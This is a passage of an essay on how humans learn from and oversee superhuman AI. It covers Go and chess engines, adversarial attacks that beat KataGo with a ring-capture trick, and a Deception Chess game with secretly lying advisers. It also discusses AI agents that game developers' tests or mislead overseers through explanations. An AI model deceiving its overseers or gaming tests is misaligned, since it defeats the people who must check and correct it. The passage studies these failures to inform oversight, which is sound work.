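The typical score hardly changed for 66 years, then rose steeply after 2016 and 2017, when AlphaGo won its matches and the first strong public engines appeared. Shin and colleagues adjusted for who was playing, so the arrival of stronger newcomers doesn't explain the rise. The scores are averages, so they don't show how the gain was spread among players. The essayist Henrik Karlsson read the graph as showing that the weakest professionals now played better than the strongest of the past. He corrected this after a reader pointed out that the narrow bands represent uncertainty about the average, not the range of players' scores.

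Choi, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *How Does AI Improve Human Decision-Making?*, found a similar rise in move quality with a different engine, Leela Zero. They examined 750,990 moves, the first 30 in each of 25,033 games from 2015 to 2019. Before February 2017, when the first strong public engine came out, a professional's move lowered the chance of winning by an average of 2.47 percentage points compared with the engine's choice. Afterwards the gap was about 0.76 points, or roughly 30 per cent, smaller.

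Players in China and South Korea, which hosted AlphaGo's public matches, improved by 0.23 to 0.32 points more than players in Japan, where interest in the program was lower. Since Japanese players had access to the same engines, this comparison probably understates the engines' effect. Players under 28 improved by 0.21 to 0.27 points more than older ones. Both results make it likely that engines caused the improvement, but neither shows whether players memorized more or understood more.

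### New moves and their quality

Shin and colleagues treated early departure from all previous games as a sign of independent thinking. For each game, they found the first move that produced a sequence not already in their database and subtracted its number from 60, so a game whose sequence became new at the tenth move scored 50 for novelty. Scores had drifted down for decades, because each year's games added to the sequences already played, but they jumped after 2016–17.

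They then estimated the average quality of novel moves and of all other moves, before and after the engines arrived. The table shows how each average differs from that of an ordinary move before the engines, in percentage points of winning probability.

| | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary moves | 0 | +0.60 | 0.60 |
| Novel moves | −0.61 | +0.50 | 1.11 |

Novel moves improved almost twice as much as ordinary ones, but they started lower and were still slightly worse afterwards. Scientific American reported that novel moves now contribute more than known ones to better decisions. That is true of how much the moves improved, but not of how good they are. Only one of the 60 moves in each game counts as novel by this definition, so novel moves account for only about 3 per cent of the total gain. Most of the improvement must come from other moves, even if novelty is a sign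 of bolder thinking.

In the main text of Shin and colleagues' article, about 40 per cent of all the moves in the data matched KataGo's first choice and about 60 per cent didn't. The moves that didn't match also improved, but the main text does not give their share of the total gain. Outside the research, Karlsson presents these percentages as shares of the improvement, with 60 per cent coming from moves that deviated from the engine's choice and 40 per cent from moves that players could have memorized.

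### Could memory explain the improvement?

Shin and colleagues knew that players might simply have memorized the engines' moves, and they tested this in five ways:

- They removed every move that matched KataGo's first choice. The quality of the remaining moves still rose.
- They looked at later moves. By move 21, 99 per cent of games had reached a sequence that nobody had played before, yet quality also rose for moves 21 to 50.
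- They looked at replies to an opponent who had just departed from KataGo's choices for the first time. These replies improved too.
- They removed novel moves that matched KataGo's choice and still found that games became new earlier.
- They added 600,000 moves from games between engines to the database, as if the engines had played them just before 2016. A player who copied an engine's novelty would then no longer count as original, but the rise in novelty hardly changed.

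They concluded that memorization can't be the whole explanation.

A Go teacher disagrees in *Can superhuman AI help us improve?*, a post on the blog tuesdaybornwhale. The teacher ran no new analysis but reread the published results as a competitive player. The main objection is that the tests treat Go like chess. In chess every piece can affect the next move, so a player who leaves a known position usually has to work out the moves without relying on memory. In Go the corners hardly affect each other early in the game, and players memorize patterns for one corner at a time. A whole-board position can therefore be new even though both players have memorized every part of it. One practice game the teacher describes departed from a database of 80,000 games at move 7, but by move 36 both players had still made only moves they had memorized for that part of the board.

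If a professional knows 20 patterns for a corner, the four corners allow 20⁴, or 160,000, combinations, even before counting the different orders in which players can start them. That is more than the roughly 98,000 games in Shin and colleagues' data. A few new patterns can combine into many new openings, which also explains how novelty could rise in the same years as players converged on a few corner patterns. The 600,000 engine moves amount to about 10,000 games of 60 moves each, too few to cover many of these combinations, so the fifth test can't rule out memorization either.

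The teacher's second objection is that players may also have memorized moves that differ from KataGo's first choice. Early in a game, more than ten moves are often about equally good, and strong players know most of them. A player who picks the engine's third choice may have learned it from the engine along with the first. Because the move is familiar, a good reply to it may also come from memory. The teacher estimates making only five to ten real decisions before move 60 in a typical tournament game.

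These objections hold against the tests, because memorized corner patterns could produce all five results. They don't prove that memorization explains the whole improvement. To argue that it does, the teacher relies on a finding that the improvement disappears after move 60. Choi and colleagues' 2021 study found a similar pattern. Young players' extra gain averaged 0.209 points a move over the first 30 moves but 0.053 over the first 180. If both averages cover the same players and games, the extra gain over moves 31 to 180 was about 0.02 points a move, a tenth of the gain in the opening.

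Choi and colleagues suggest that engines help most in the opening because its many possibilities are hardest for people to judge. They also give a simpler explanation, which is that a player who plays 100 practice games against an engine sees much the same early moves 100 times but each later position only once. That repetition would help players who try to understand the moves, but it would help players who memorize them much more.

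### A weakness in the quality index

The finding that improvement stops at move 60 also depends on measuring moves by winning probability, which the teacher criticises for another reason. White receives extra points, called *komi*, for moving second. On the teacher's computer, White has a 44 per cent chance of winning on an empty board with 6.5 points of *komi* and a 60 per cent chance with 7.5, so one point in an even game can change the winning probability by 16 percentage points. When one side's chance is already down to 10 per cent, a one-point mistake barely changes it, and no mistake can lower it by more than 10 percentage points.

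The teacher thinks this matters little when comparing moves at the same stage of different games. But more games have a clear leader later on, and the index barely changes when players improve in those games. A player who learned to lose one point instead of two in the middle game might show little change. The lack of improvement after move 60 is therefore weaker evidence of stagnation than it looks. KataGo can also estimate the lead in points, so researchers could repeat the comparison with that measure.

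By the same conversion, the measured gain in the opening seems small. A player makes 15 of the first 30 moves, and 15 improvements of 0.76 percentage points add up to about 11 percentage points of winning probability. If one point on the board is worth 10 to 20 percentage points at that stage, as the teacher says, the total gain is about one point on the board or less. Professionals sometimes win by half a point, so the gain still matters, but it does not require a deep change in how they understand the game.

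Choi and colleagues found two further changes that may count against the teacher's view. Players made 0.15 to 0.50 fewer errors per game, where an error is a move that lowers the chance of winning by at least 10 percentage points. Their worst mistake lowered their chance of winning by 4 to 7 percentage points less than before. If these figures cover whole games, they suggest that professionals also improved after the opening. But the study's main data cover only the first 30 moves, where players could make fewer large errors through memorization.

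A better test would use individual corners instead of the whole board. Researchers could find games in which an opponent left a popular corner pattern with a clearly inferior move that almost nobody had played there, and measure how well the player punished it. A player who had only memorized the pattern would have no prepared answer, but one who understood it would know what the inferior move had failed to protect. If professionals had become better at this since 2017, that would be good evidence that they understood the patterns. Shin and colleagues' third test comes closest, but it includes departures that barely weaken a player's position.

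### Extracting ideas from AlphaZero

Players usually have to infer an engine's reasons from its moves. Researchers at DeepMind and Oxford tried to extract ideas directly from AlphaZero's network and teach them to grandmasters (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*). McGrath and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, had already found many human chess concepts in the network, although it had not been trained on human games. This gave the researchers some reason to expect that people could learn what the network had learned.

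When AlphaZero evaluates a chess position, its network turns the board into long lists of numbers, called activations. Schut and colleagues define a concept as a set of weights that turns one of these lists into a single score, the weighted sum of its numbers. To find a concept, they took a line of play that AlphaZero chose and another that it had examined and rejected. They then looked for weights *v* such that

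*v* · *z*⁺ₜ > *v* · *z*⁻ₜ

at every step *t* of the two lines, where *z*⁺ₜ holds the activations in the chosen line and *z*⁻ₜ those in the rejected line. Among all the weights that meet this condition, they picked the set with the smallest total size, which makes most of the weights zero and leaves only the few numbers that separate the two lines. If AlphaZero seemed to be avoiding something instead of aiming for it, they reversed the inequality. They also compared the chosen line with several rejected ones, to make it less likely that the weights picked up an accident of one position.

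At this point nobody knows what the score means in chess terms, and many of the scores mean nothing useful, so the researchers used two filters. One tested whether a concept could be taught. The researchers took an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero that agreed with the full program's best move in fewer than one in five of the concept's positions. They trained this student briefly on some of those positions and tested it on others. If it improved more than a student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games, the concept contained something a learner could use in other positions. This filter removed 97.6 per cent of the concepts.

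The second filter tested for novelty. The researchers ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games through the network. They kept a concept only if they could reconstruct its weights more accurately from the patterns in AlphaZero's games than from those in human games. This removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining concepts, so fewer than 18 in every 1,000 passed both filters. A concept that passes may still not be new to people, since human games record only what players chose to do, and grandmasters know plans that they rarely use.

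### What four grandmasters learned

The participants were Vladimir Kramnik, Gukesh Dommaraju, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Schut and colleagues' 2023 preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, gives their results without saying whose they are. Each grandmaster first solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, with four puzzles for each. They then saw the same positions again with AlphaZero's main lines. Finally they solved new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The preprint reports percentages, which correspond to these numbers of puzzles:

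| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 52 (46%) |

All four grandmasters improved, though one solved only one more puzzle than before. If the two sets of puzzles were equally hard and the answers independent, luck alone would produce an overall difference this large in about one trial in 40. But the researchers admit that the difficulty varied, and there was no comparison group of grandmasters who practised without AlphaZero's lines. After seeing a dozen answers that broke the usual rules, a strong player might also start to prefer the odd-looking move without knowing why it was good. The journal article is more cautious than the preprint and says only that the results "suggest an improvement".

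The score can also understate players' understanding. In the final round, grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments but chose a different one, which counted as a failure even if they had understood the idea behind AlphaZero's move.

The grandmasters' comments are more informative. In one position, White's natural move was to develop a bishop to the square e3. AlphaZero first put the bishop on g5, to tempt Black into attacking it with a pawn move to h6, and then retreated to e3. After seeing this, the grandmaster explained that the pawn on h6 made Black's planned advance on the other side of the king less effective and gave White's own pawns something to attack. The researchers found a further reason in AlphaZero's analysis. With the pawn on h6, White could later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and come out ahead because Black's king was exposed, whereas the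 same sacrifice lost the game if the pawn was still on h7.

The grandmaster checked the move by its reasons, even though this came after seeing the machine's answer. The grandmaster could say what the bishop move achieved and which pawn it depended on, and someone who knew that wouldn't play the follow-up in the wrong position. On new puzzles about the same concept, this grandmaster's score rose from zero out of four to two out of four.

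Other ideas didn't transfer. One concept was to play for space while behind in material. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's pawn move in the first round, but not the plan that followed it. In the last round, the grandmaster rejected AlphaZero's move because Black seemed able to keep an extra pawn. Schut and colleagues suggest that people have rules about what matters most, such as getting the king to safety early, and that AlphaZero learned without these rules. A player then has to learn when to break an old rule, and four examples may not be enough.

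The researchers taught the concepts through examples instead of putting them into words, and they say that naming a concept tends to oversimplify it. Their experiment suggests that strong players can apply what they learn from a machine to new positions. It doesn't show how often players do this by themselves with an ordinary engine, which doesn't sort its moves by idea.

### Intuition without reasons

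Professional Go players mostly describe learning that they can't put into words, as Kim Chae-young did when she spoke of a gut feeling. In an interview that Choi and colleagues quote in their 2021 study, Shin Jin-seo said that players used to replay a game together afterward and argue about which move was the critical mistake. Now the engine shows where the winning probability fell, he said, and this discussion has become "almost meaningless". He also called the help he got from training with engines limitless.

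The engine identifies a mistake but doesn't explain it, so players can correct the move without learning what was wrong with their reasoning. Karlsson suspects that many amateurs use engines this way, jumping to the moves where their chances drop. He also wonders whether explanations had been holding people back, since the old ones simplified positions to make them manageable. Players who absorb thousands of engine games may develop better instincts by ignoring those explanations.

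An amateur Go player who replied to Karlsson's essay argued that an isolated engine move teaches little, because a slight change in the surrounding stones can make it wrong, but that people can learn more by testing the move against the engine. If a recommended move seems to have an obvious refutation, a player can enter the refutation, see the engine's answer, and discover that it works because of one particular stone. The player then knows which stone to look for next time. This method requires a program that people can run themselves. Karlsson cites a related paper that dates the improvement in professional play to about 18 months after AlphaGo's match, when the open-source Leela Zero appeared. The delay fits this account, but it also fits the idea that players needed a program to supply moves to memorize.

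Intuition that works in new positions is more than memory, even if the player can't put it into words. Professionals relied on such intuition before there were strong engines, but a stronger player could usually challenge it with a concrete reply. A player who now picks up an intuition from an engine without learning the reasons can test it only against that engine. The Go teacher does know individual players who have clearly improved by using engines, and is trying to learn what they do differently from those who haven't.

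### Two stones against KataGo

Shin Jin-seo played a match against KataGo in July 2026, ten years after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. He chose the two-stone head start, worth about 18 points. Son quotes him as saying that people can't beat the machine in an even game, but that three stones would make him the favourite. According to Yangcheng Evening News' *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), he had five hours for each game plus 30 seconds a move after that, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and couldn't calculate during his turns.

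Shin Jin-seo lost the first game, in which KataGo's unfamiliar second move had spoiled his preparation. In the second, he answered KataGo's invasion of a corner with the long standard pattern he had memorized. International Business Times reports that he chose the more complicated version over a simpler one that would have ended sooner. By settling a quarter of the board early, he left KataGo less room to catch up. He had to know the moves by heart, but his reason for choosing this pattern applied only to a game with a head start, so he could not have learned it from KataGo's recommendations for even games.

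Shin Jin-seo had planned to avoid fighting, as people usually do against an engine. Korea JoongAng Daily explains that when a program starts a fight or leaves a weak group undefended, its opponent assumes that it has already worked out the consequences. The human thus relies on the machine's record even while playing against it, and backs away from moves that might be good. At move 102, however, Shin cut KataGo's large central group in two, although the newspaper reports that a fight would lower his estimated chance of winning. He later said that he had checked the clock first and would not have cut if he had been short of time. His estimated chance of winning dipped to 89 per cent at one stage, but he won the fight and the game. A similar attempt to surround KataGo's stones had failed two days earlier.

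KataGo opened the third game differently, and its human opponent won by 11.5 points after 221 moves. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that his estimated chance of winning never fell below 95 per cent. He said the program's weakness was being "too perfect", since it doesn't take desperate risks even when it is behind. This shows some understanding of how KataGo plays, but not necessarily of why its moves are good.

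Two wins in three games are weak evidence of Shin Jin-seo's strength. The 95 per cent lower bound on his true chance of winning a game at this handicap is about 14 per cent, and he said he couldn't be confident of beating KataGo consistently with two stones. Even so, the result makes the pessimistic forecasts look wrong. Some analysts had thought a top professional might need six stones. International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1* quotes him before the match as hoping only to narrow the gap.

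The commentator Park Jung-sang, a top-ranked professional, credited the result to ten years of training with engines. Without that training, he told The Korea Times, even a three-stone handicap would hardly have been enough. If he is right, professionals have gained at least one stone in strength, which was estimated to be worth roughly nine points in this match. That is about ten times the gain that Choi and colleagues' figures imply for the first 30 moves. Either professionals have also improved greatly in the part of the game they can't memorize, or much of what Park saw was skill at playing specifically against engines.

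## Failures that a winning record did not reveal

Shin Jin-seo needed a head start of two stones to beat KataGo in July 2026. About three years earlier, Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, had given KataGo a head start of nine stones and won. A professional with that advantage would beat practically any opponent, human or machine. Pelrine won because his team had found a kind of position that KataGo badly misjudged, and he had learned how to bring it about.

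### Training a program to beat one opponent

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program, called an adversary, only to beat one fixed version of KataGo. They could run KataGo's network on any position, as anyone who downloads it can, but did not use its internal weights. KataGo had learned by playing against itself, but the adversary played against the fixed KataGo and learned only from its own side of those games. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

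An adversary that always loses learns little, so the researchers first trained it against an early, weak version of KataGo from the program's published training history. Whenever the adversary won often enough, they switched to a later version, and at the end they let KataGo search more deeply.

The first adversary exploited the way Go games end. A game ends when both players pass, and the rules used for computer games then count the board as it stands. KataGo passed while stray enemy stones remained in territory it controlled, so that territory did not count and KataGo lost. The adversary won 99.9 per cent of games this way against KataGo without search, but the trick was close to a technicality, since human players would normally agree that such stones were dead. When the researchers stopped KataGo from passing too early, the adversary lost all 1,000 test games.

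They then repeated the training, and the second adversary found a more serious flaw. In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by filling all its liberties, the empty points next to it. The adversary places a small group where KataGo's stones will surround it in a ring, then fills the ring's liberties from outside and captures the whole ring. A human player would usually see the danger and save the stones. KataGo's estimate of its own winning chances typically stayed above 99 per cent for most of the game and often collapsed only one move before the capture. AlphaFold, by contrast, gives low confidence scores to many of its doubtful regions.

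The table shows how often the second adversary beat the standard version of KataGo, which had no block on passing.

| Search by KataGo, in visits per move | Games | Won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

A visit is one step of KataGo's search, roughly one position examined. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans at 4,096 visits. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move even on expensive home hardware. The attack's win rate at ten million visits rests on only 50 games, so the true rate could be anywhere between about 58 and 84 per cent. Deeper search clearly helps KataGo, but no practical amount removes the flaw.

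By the Elo formula, the adversary's score of 97.3 per cent against KataGo corresponds to a lead of about 620 points, yet the adversary loses to amateurs, whom KataGo beats easily. Ratings place all players on a single line, so they cannot describe three players who beat one another in a circle. An engine's rating therefore predicts its results against opponents who play normally, but not against one that has trained on its weaknesses. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) reports a similar gap in a card game. Programs that were closely matched against each other came out 28 points apart against an opponent trained to exploit them, although the researchers ran that training only once for each program.

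Pelrine learned the ring attack by studying the adversary's games, then played without computer help. He won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program that other people ran on a public server. He also beat KataGo and another engine, Leela Zero, when each used 100,000 visits per move. According to the team's own summary, *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023), the strategy is simple enough to teach to others.

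### Why years of strong play had not shown it

Professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited either weakness. The program's training made the second one hard to find. In training, KataGo played only opponents that evaluated positions as it did, so neither side's evaluations favored building a ring, and the games contained few examples of one.

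David Wu, who created KataGo, offers a possible explanation for the failure in Go in a March 2026 interview with Go Magic, *David Wu on Building KataGo*. A group is safe if it has two real eyes, which are empty points inside it that the opponent can't fill. Players use a rule of thumb that an eye is usually false, meaning it won't last, if the opponent holds two of the four points diagonally next to it. The rule works for ordinary groups but can fail for a group that loops back on itself, because the loop may hold the stones together anyway. Wu thinks networks wrongly apply such rules to these loops, though he says nobody is sure of the cause. The exception also confuses people, but they usually understand it after a short explanation.

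Human games did not expose the flaw either, because the trick fails against people. A human opponent could easily save the ring, leaving the attacker with a weak position around it.

Suppose that a decisive ring turns up by chance in one game in 10,000, which is an invented figure. The probability that *n* games contain none is

(1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ

or 99.4 per cent for 60 games, the length of AlphaGo's unbeaten online run, and 90 per cent for 1,000. Even a program that lost every such game would have an excellent record. Against an opponent who can force a ring every time, that record predicts almost nothing.

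This failure counts against treating tested results as a sufficient check. The record did not reveal the problem, but a person who counted the ring's liberties would have seen it. The record was never meant to cover such opponents, but before the attack, people who relied on it had no way of knowing that it left out rings.

### Three attempts at a repair

Wu responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08 per cent of KataGo's training games from ring positions. By May 2023 the old adversary won none of 50 games against the new version, even when KataGo used only 32 visits per move. Wang and colleagues then trained their adversary further against the new version, and it won 47 per cent of 400 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, still using rings but in a slightly different form.

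Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested Wu's repair after KataGo had received more than twice as much of this training, along with two defences of their own. In the first, they trained an attacker and a defender in turn for nine rounds. In the second, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer. A convolutional network builds up its representation of the board from small neighbourhoods, so it might have trouble recognising a large ring, while a vision transformer can relate distant points directly. The program they trained with the new network beat Go professionals in two games out of three.

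| Defence | KataGo-style program's visits per move | Won by a newly trained adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions, to December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same, to May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

All the adversaries in the table used rings, and a human expert could also carry out several of the attacks. The ring attacks differed only subtly, and people found them about equally easy to defend against, but training the programs on one did not reliably protect them from another. Tseng and colleagues also found an attack without rings. KataGo would needlessly give up two stones in order to capture one back, but the rule against repeating a position forbade the recapture. That adversary won 91 per cent of games when KataGo used 512 visits, but did worse against deeper search.

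The defences did increase the computing needed for attacks. After the nine rounds, Tseng and colleagues trained a fresh adversary with less than 5 per cent of the computing power spent on the defender. It won 81 per cent of games at 512 visits but only 4 per cent at 4,096. In the nine-round scheme, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them, so the researchers hope that faster ways of finding attacks might eventually produce a robust program. Because the transformer had the same flaw, they now suspect that self-play training is a more likely cause than the type of network.

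In an interview with Frank Lantz for *go lives* (August 2026), the American Go teacher Nate Morse says that the obvious form of the attack no longer works on KataGo because its developers have trained it on those positions. Wu agrees that KataGo now judges the vast majority of them correctly, but calls the problem "still unsolved" because a large enough ring with an unusual combination of features can still defeat the network. These are the two most recent accounts, and neither describes a new adversary trained against the 2026 version. All the earlier defences failed when they were tested against newly trained adversaries.

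KataGo can also misjudge rare positions when no opponent is trying to exploit its weaknesses. The best-known example is problem 120 of the *Igo Hatsuyōron*, a Japanese collection from the early 1700s. One side can capture more than a dozen stones in a single move, but doing so at the wrong moment loses a larger fight. According to *Updates and a New Run*, a post on the trading firm Jane Street's blog, earlier engines almost completely failed to understand the problem. Wu trained a copy of KataGo from that position alone for a week, and it found moves he had not seen in human analysis. Volunteers then continued the training for months and tried to refute the results. Wu thinks that for a time people and the program together did slightly better than either alone.

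### Advisers who may be lying

A person who relies on advice may also face an adviser who, unlike KataGo, misleads them on purpose. In 2023 a member of the LessWrong forum set up *Deception Chess* to test whether a weak player could cope with such advisers. The player had to beat a stronger opponent with help from three advisers who were stronger still. One adviser wanted him to win and the other two secretly wanted him to lose. All three could explain their suggestions and criticise one another's.

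In the first game, the player, Alex, was rated roughly 700 points below his advisers, and his opponent was a chess program of intermediate strength. The group discussed the moves in an online chat for about two and a half hours. Alex won, but afterwards he thought there was a 70 per cent chance that the wrong adviser was the honest one.

The dishonest adviser Alex trusted had planned to give good advice until he had earned Alex's confidence and then betray him, but the chess program collapsed too early. At move 21 the honest adviser recommended an active queen move. The dishonest adviser privately agreed that it was best but told Alex the queen might get trapped. Alex believed him and chose a quieter move. An engine later showed that the queen could have been trapped, so the lie had saved Alex from a serious mistake. At move 30 the honest adviser proposed giving up material to reach a winning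 ending. Everyone found this suspicious, and Alex played something else.

Explanations made Alex trust a liar and distrust sound advice, though he still found them useful. He said he recognised many good moves he would not have thought of, and that judging a suggestion was much easier than inventing one. He paid little attention to who was honest and instead compared the positions the suggested moves would lead to. He also avoided risky lines and treated agreement among all three advisers as a strong sign.

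The second game went worse. The player was a beginner, and the gap between him and his advisers was larger. He could not follow lines longer than a move or two, so the honest adviser could not use them to justify his suggestions, and the discussion turned to general principles that the liars could use just as well. Late in the game one liar recommended capturing a rook. The honest adviser called this a terrible blunder, but the player was short of time and took the rook at once. He lost his queen and then the game.

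The organiser ran only these two games. The first opponent played badly, and the second player had trouble with chess notation and thought that only one adviser was lying. The games fit the idea that explanations help less as the skill gap grows, but two games are far too few to establish it. OpenAI's "sneaky" mathematics program, whose solutions became harder for people to judge, is somewhat better evidence that explanations can mislead.

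### Which check catches which failure

Each kind of check misses some of these failures:

| Failure | Check by reasons | Check by results | Check by measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare position | Sometimes. People quickly learn to save a ring, but have argued over problem 120 for centuries | Only if the tests include such positions | Yes, if a program can prove the answer |
| Adversary | Sometimes. Amateurs beat the ring adversary | Not from ordinary games, though a newly trained adversary can expose the flaw | Yes, but only for positions that someone has measured |
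| Dishonest adviser | Partly, if the skill gap is small | No, if the adviser stays honest until the decisive moment | Yes, if the person can test the advice before acting on it |
| Error shared by everyone who uses one engine | Yes, if someone works the position out without the engine | Not if both players trust the same wrong evaluation | Yes |

Measurement does best in the table but is seldom available in Go. A solver, a program that searches until it has proved an answer, can settle some local problems about whether a group lives or dies. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) analyses 83 such solved problems. To save work, the solver searches only the part of the board that affects the group. No comparable method can settle an opening move, whose effects may extend across the whole board.

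Asking a second Go engine may not reveal a misjudged ring, because several engines share the weakness. If two engines each misjudged one position in 100, both would be wrong on only one in 10,000 if their errors were independent, but on one in 100 if they had the same flaw. The ring adversary had trained only against KataGo and was too weak to beat amateurs, but it still won 6.1 per cent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo. Tony Wang, the study's first author, wrote in an online comment that two Chinese engines, Golaxy and FineArt, misjudged the same test positions as KataGo. He cautioned that an opponent may not be able to force such positions in a game. People have since used ring attacks to beat FineArt and several other engines.

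Errors that an attacker can't use to win games may last longer, because nobody gains by exposing them. *KataGo 9x9 Opening Books update* (2026) announces a new edition of a large collection of KataGo's analysis for the small 9×9 board. Most lines rated as draws in the 2024 edition are still rated as draws, but the evaluations of some variations have changed sharply, so at least one edition must have been badly wrong about each of those. Two players who had both studied the 2024 edition could have repeated the same mistake against each other without noticing.

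A strong player who still works out positions for himself can sometimes break this agreement. Morse recalls commentaries in which Shin Jin-seo called a move KataGo recommended an error and said another move was correct. Morse thinks such errors are now small.

### Why players still use KataGo

Most Go players were not troubled by the ring attack. Morse believes KataGo misjudges many other patterns, but sees no point in hunting for them, since the developers would only train the program on whatever people found. He also says the ring attack played no part in Shin's victory over KataGo.

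This is a good reply for someone who studies with KataGo and then plays against people. The opponent gains nothing by building a ring, because the player will notice it even though the engine might not. The player also chooses every move at the board, so the engine's blind spots can do harm only through moves learned beforehand, and a bad one will lose the player a game or two at most.

The reply fails when the engine plays by itself against people who want to beat it. Pelrine's opponent on the public server was playing this way, and it lost despite its rank. Training the original ring adversary took about 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo, but once the attack was public, people could learn it from a few game records. The developers' repairs also came after the losses, which is acceptable only when the losses do little harm.

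Even in Go, whether a player exploits an AI's flaw depends partly on etiquette. The Korea Times reports that Shin received a bonus of 50 million won, about $36,000, for each game he won against KataGo. Morse says that Shin could have tried an exploit but that it "would have been lame", and doubts that the known one would have worked. Wang and colleagues mention automated trading as a field where a similar flaw could have dire consequences. A rival firm that found one would have a strong incentive to use it.

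## Whether these cases predict how people will supervise AI agents

Sceptics conclude that the history of chess, Go, protein science and trading is a poor guide to how people will supervise AI agents, because agents' mistakes may do more harm. A Go engine that misjudges a ring of stones only loses a game, whereas an agent acts for a person, so its mistakes may reach a company's software, customers or bank account before anyone has looked at them.

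### Why the record might not carry over

Games have fixed rules, and everyone agrees who won. Developers train an engine only to win, so players know the purpose of its moves. Players could learn how far to trust engines by copying them and sometimes losing, because a bad move could lose them only a game. Laboratories can measure a protein's shape, and DeepMind trained AlphaFold to match measured shapes rather than to please its users.

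People who supervise AI agents often lack quick, clear feedback on the results. Suppose a company asks an agent to cut the cost of customer support, and the agent makes it harder for customers to reach a person. The savings appear in next month's accounts, but customers leave over the next two years, and the company can't easily separate this loss from the effects of prices and competitors. A manager who judges the agent by its monthly savings will miss the harm. The agent may also have learned in training to satisfy its developers' tests, which don't always measure what users want.

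On this view, professionals could stop trying to understand a machine's reasons because their fields supplied a good substitute, so their experience is no evidence about people who lack one. The argument is strongest for chess and Go and weakest for trading, where results are noisy, an error can ruin a firm and other people may lose money too. Trading firms still used models they couldn't explain, though Man AHL adopted them slowly and regulators made brokers put limits on orders.

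### The reply, and a gap in it

Professional Go players had time between tournaments to study an opening, and could test any reply against an engine at home. Many still developed an intuition for the moves without learning the reasons for them. Those who expect people to stop checking AI agents' work argue that if people do without reasons when they have time to look for them, they will do so sooner under a deadline or pressure from a competitor.

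Go players had little to lose from a bad move, which may be why they accepted recommendations without reasons. If so, their behaviour doesn't predict what people will do when mistakes are serious. Structural biologists, by contrast, kept measuring protein structures experimentally, and Man AHL waited about two years before using its system to trade clients' money. A better test would be a field where people are short of time and mistakes matter.

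The sceptics and their opponents are also partly answering different questions. One is whether people will stop following the reasons behind an AI's recommendations, and the other is whether the check that replaces those reasons will be good enough. Agent work could differ from chess in ways that make it more dangerous, but no less likely, for people to stop following the reasons.

### Which way each difference pushes

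**Speed and clarity of results.** Slow results make a track record less useful. Suppose agents make 100 changes a day to a company's software, one change in 1,000 contains a hidden fault, and a fault takes 90 days to show. At any time the software then contains about

100 × 0.001 × 90 = 9

faults that nobody has found. If faults showed within a day, as a bad chess move usually does, it would contain 0.1 on average. Slow results are therefore a good reason to keep checking by other means. Structural biologists did so, but their archive and journals demanded data. Without such a demand, a delay can have the opposite effect, because people who stop checking don't see the harm for a long time.

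**Cost and reversibility of errors.** For a company, the main cost of review is usually the reviewer's time. If *m* is the share of changes with a serious fault, *h* the share of those faults that a reviewer catches, *C* the cost of a missed fault and *t* the cost of one review, then review pays when

*m* × *h* × *C* > *t*

If one change in 100 is faulty, a reviewer catches half the faults, and each review costs $50, then reviewing a change saves money only if a missed fault costs more than $10,000. If the agent improves and only one change in 1,000 is faulty, the threshold rises to $100,000. A company that follows this arithmetic will stop reviewing most changes and keep reviewing those that could do great harm. That is sensible if the company can tell beforehand which changes those are, but the ruinous change at Knight Capital was a routine installation.

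Competition pushes companies to check AI agents' work less, and no rule restrains them the way the ban on engines during games restrains chess players. A company that reads every change its agents make falls behind only if its rivals stop reading theirs, just as a chess player who sticks to moves they can follow falls behind only if their opponents don't.

A chess player who copies a bad move loses the game, but when an AI agent's mistake harms customers or strangers, the company that chose not to check may pay only part of the cost. If it pays a fifth, the $10,000 threshold above becomes $50,000, and the company will skip reviews that would be worthwhile once everyone's losses are counted. US regulators address the same problem in trading by requiring brokers to limit orders.

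An AI agent might mislead its users. If it has learned to satisfy tests, it can build a good record while doing something they would reject. Its explanations may not help, as OpenAI's "sneaky" mathematics program showed. This possibility makes checks that the agent can't influence more valuable, such as an independent measurement or a spending limit that a separate program enforces, but it doesn't make people more likely to use them.

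### Software: twice the output, thinner review

Rivalry and shared losses encourage people to check less, and software companies now provide early evidence of how strong this effect is. Programmers normally submit a change as a pull request, which a colleague reads before anyone merges it into the shared code. This is a check by reasons, because the reviewer is supposed to understand what the change does.

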